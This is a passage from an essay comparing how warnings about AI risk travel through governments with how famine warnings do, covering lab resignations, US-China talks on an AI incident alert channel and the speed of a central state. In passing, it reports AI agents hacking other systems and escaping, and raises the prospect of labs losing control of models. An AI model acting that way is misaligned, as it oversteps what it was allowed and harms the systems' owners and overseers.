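Employees have given the broadest warnings. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month also reported that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent but judged current models to be low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company,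 calling its culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

Anyone who did the same in China would run a much greater legal risk, since posting a false rumour there is a crime if 500 people share it. But American readers can't easily check these warnings. A reporter can visit a village and see whether people are starving, but an estimate of extinction risk is a judgement about something that has not happened. Someone who resigns may also be unable to disclose the technical evidence behind the estimate.

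### Whether the warnings changed policy

Public alarm did not persuade the American president to restrict AI. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that at a White House meeting in September, Donald Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the same meeting. So the leader with fewer domestic critics sounded more worried. But Xi gives up little by urging safeguards on a country that is ahead, and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* dismissed Anthropic's call for slower development as a "Cold War" tactic.

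Each government therefore has a reason to suspect that a warning is an attempt to hold it back. Such suspicion is a failure at the third step, like Mao's disbelief in reports of hunger.

The European Commission has responded more directly. In December 2026 Reuters, again citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after the companies disclosed that their agents had hacked other systems. This is the best evidence so far that disclosure can lead towards enforcement in a democracy. But an investigation does not itself change what laboratories may do, and the companies may argue that the law exempts their tests. Companies may also disclose less if they expect to be punished for what they disclose.

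The new laws are only weak evidence of the autumn warnings' effect, because California, New York and the EU had all passed theirs before 2026. They do show that elected governments can legislate about a danger before it causes a disaster.

### The alert channel between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although Beijing had long wanted to reopen the subject. The first Chinese statement did not mention the proposal.

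China accepted within a week. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that by 26 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, both governments had announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI risks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the agreement followed weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation. These calls may have helped, but according to a Nikkei report that Stanciuc cites, Washington had already intended to raise cyberattacks and the misuse of agents. The two governments could have reached the agreement because they feared each other's attacks, even if no one had resigned.

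By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as quoted by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That agreement does not address the danger of a laboratory losing control of its own model.

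The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a useful precedent. After the Chernobyl explosion, the Soviet government made no public announcement for two days, until monitors at a Swedish power station had picked up the radiation. Governments adopted the convention five months later. Radiation crosses borders and foreign instruments can detect it, so a government that hides a large accident is likely to be caught. An escaped AI agent may leave traces on foreign computers, but other countries could not detect a dangerous model this way if it stayed inside a laboratory.

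The channel also depends on each country's own reporting, since a government can pass on only what its companies and officials have told it. Even then it may hesitate to share what it knows, because an alert would show a rival how advanced its models are and where its defences are weak.

### Where the comparison with famine fails

The comparison with famine fits best inside an organisation. An engineer who finds a fault in a model reports it to managers who want to release the model on time, much as commune officials reported to superiors with quotas to meet. A company in California has no opposition party or free press within it, so the news may stop with the managers just as easily as it would in a Chinese company. The two countries differ once the engineer gives up on the managers and looks for someone else to tell.

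Famine is much easier to notice than a failure in an advanced AI model. Relatives, neighbours and travellers can all see that people are starving, but perhaps only a few dozen people understand a particular model failure, and they may all work for the same company. A free press can help protect these people and publicise what they report, but it has few ways of finding such a failure without them.

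Officials also know what to do about a famine. Indian governments had decades of droughts in which to learn the warning signs and test the remedies. A catastrophic loss of control over AI would have no precedent, and experts disagree about how likely it is and what would prevent it. Newspapers will therefore print conflicting views, and a minister who does nothing will be able to cite a respectable scientist in support.

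Another difference, and probably a more important one, is what a government gives up by acting. Famine relief is cheap, whereas slowing AI development could mean losing large economic gains and, in the view of both Washington and Beijing, letting a rival take the lead. Voters might forgive a government that refused to slow AI development for fear of falling behind, even though they would never forgive one that let people starve to save money.

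AI risk is more like the endemic hunger that Indian democracy has tolerated for decades than like famine, in that it involves no sudden crisis before the disaster itself and no identifiable group of victims to demand help. It may be even easier to neglect than hunger, because some people doubt that the risk is real, while nobody disputes that India has undernourished children. Each escape by an AI agent makes the risk somewhat more visible, since it gives reporters a definite event to describe. A political party could also make AI safety an election issue, as one in Thailand did with health care in 2001.

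One difference between famine and AI favours autocracies. Famine seldom affects a ruler's winning coalition, but a loss of control over advanced AI might threaten everyone, including the Politburo. If China's leaders came to believe that AI endangered them personally, as smog did, they would not need an election to make them act. The response would then be most likely to fail earlier, when someone has to notice the danger and convince the leaders of it.

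### The case for a central state

The Chinese government can act fast once its leaders are convinced. On 23 January 2020, three days after officials confirmed publicly that the new coronavirus was spreading between people, it closed off Wuhan, a city of about 11 million. In August 2021 it limited children to about three hours of online games a week. It could order every AI laboratory in the country to stop training, with no need to ask a legislature or wait for a court. An American president who gave the same order would face lawsuits, lobbying and a divided Congress. If a warning comes only weeks before the harm, this speed could matter more than a free press.

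The argument holds only if the leaders are right as well as convinced. Mao's government acted quickly in its mistaken campaign to kill the country's sparrows. The Wuhan lockdown was rapid, but it came after several weeks in which local officials withheld information and police reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues. Acting earlier on better information might have required less force.

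A government's power to impose a policy quickly can also make the policy harder to reverse, as China's long attempt to eliminate COVID-19 showed. If Beijing decided that the main danger was falling behind America, it could use the same power to push AI laboratories to take more risks, and few people inside China could object in public.

In November 2020 Chinese regulators suspended the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have been the largest in history. Ten days before the suspension, Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. A government that can stop a powerful company this quickly could also halt a dangerous AI release overnight, but executives who remember what followed Ma's speech have less reason to warn the government that its own policy is dangerous.
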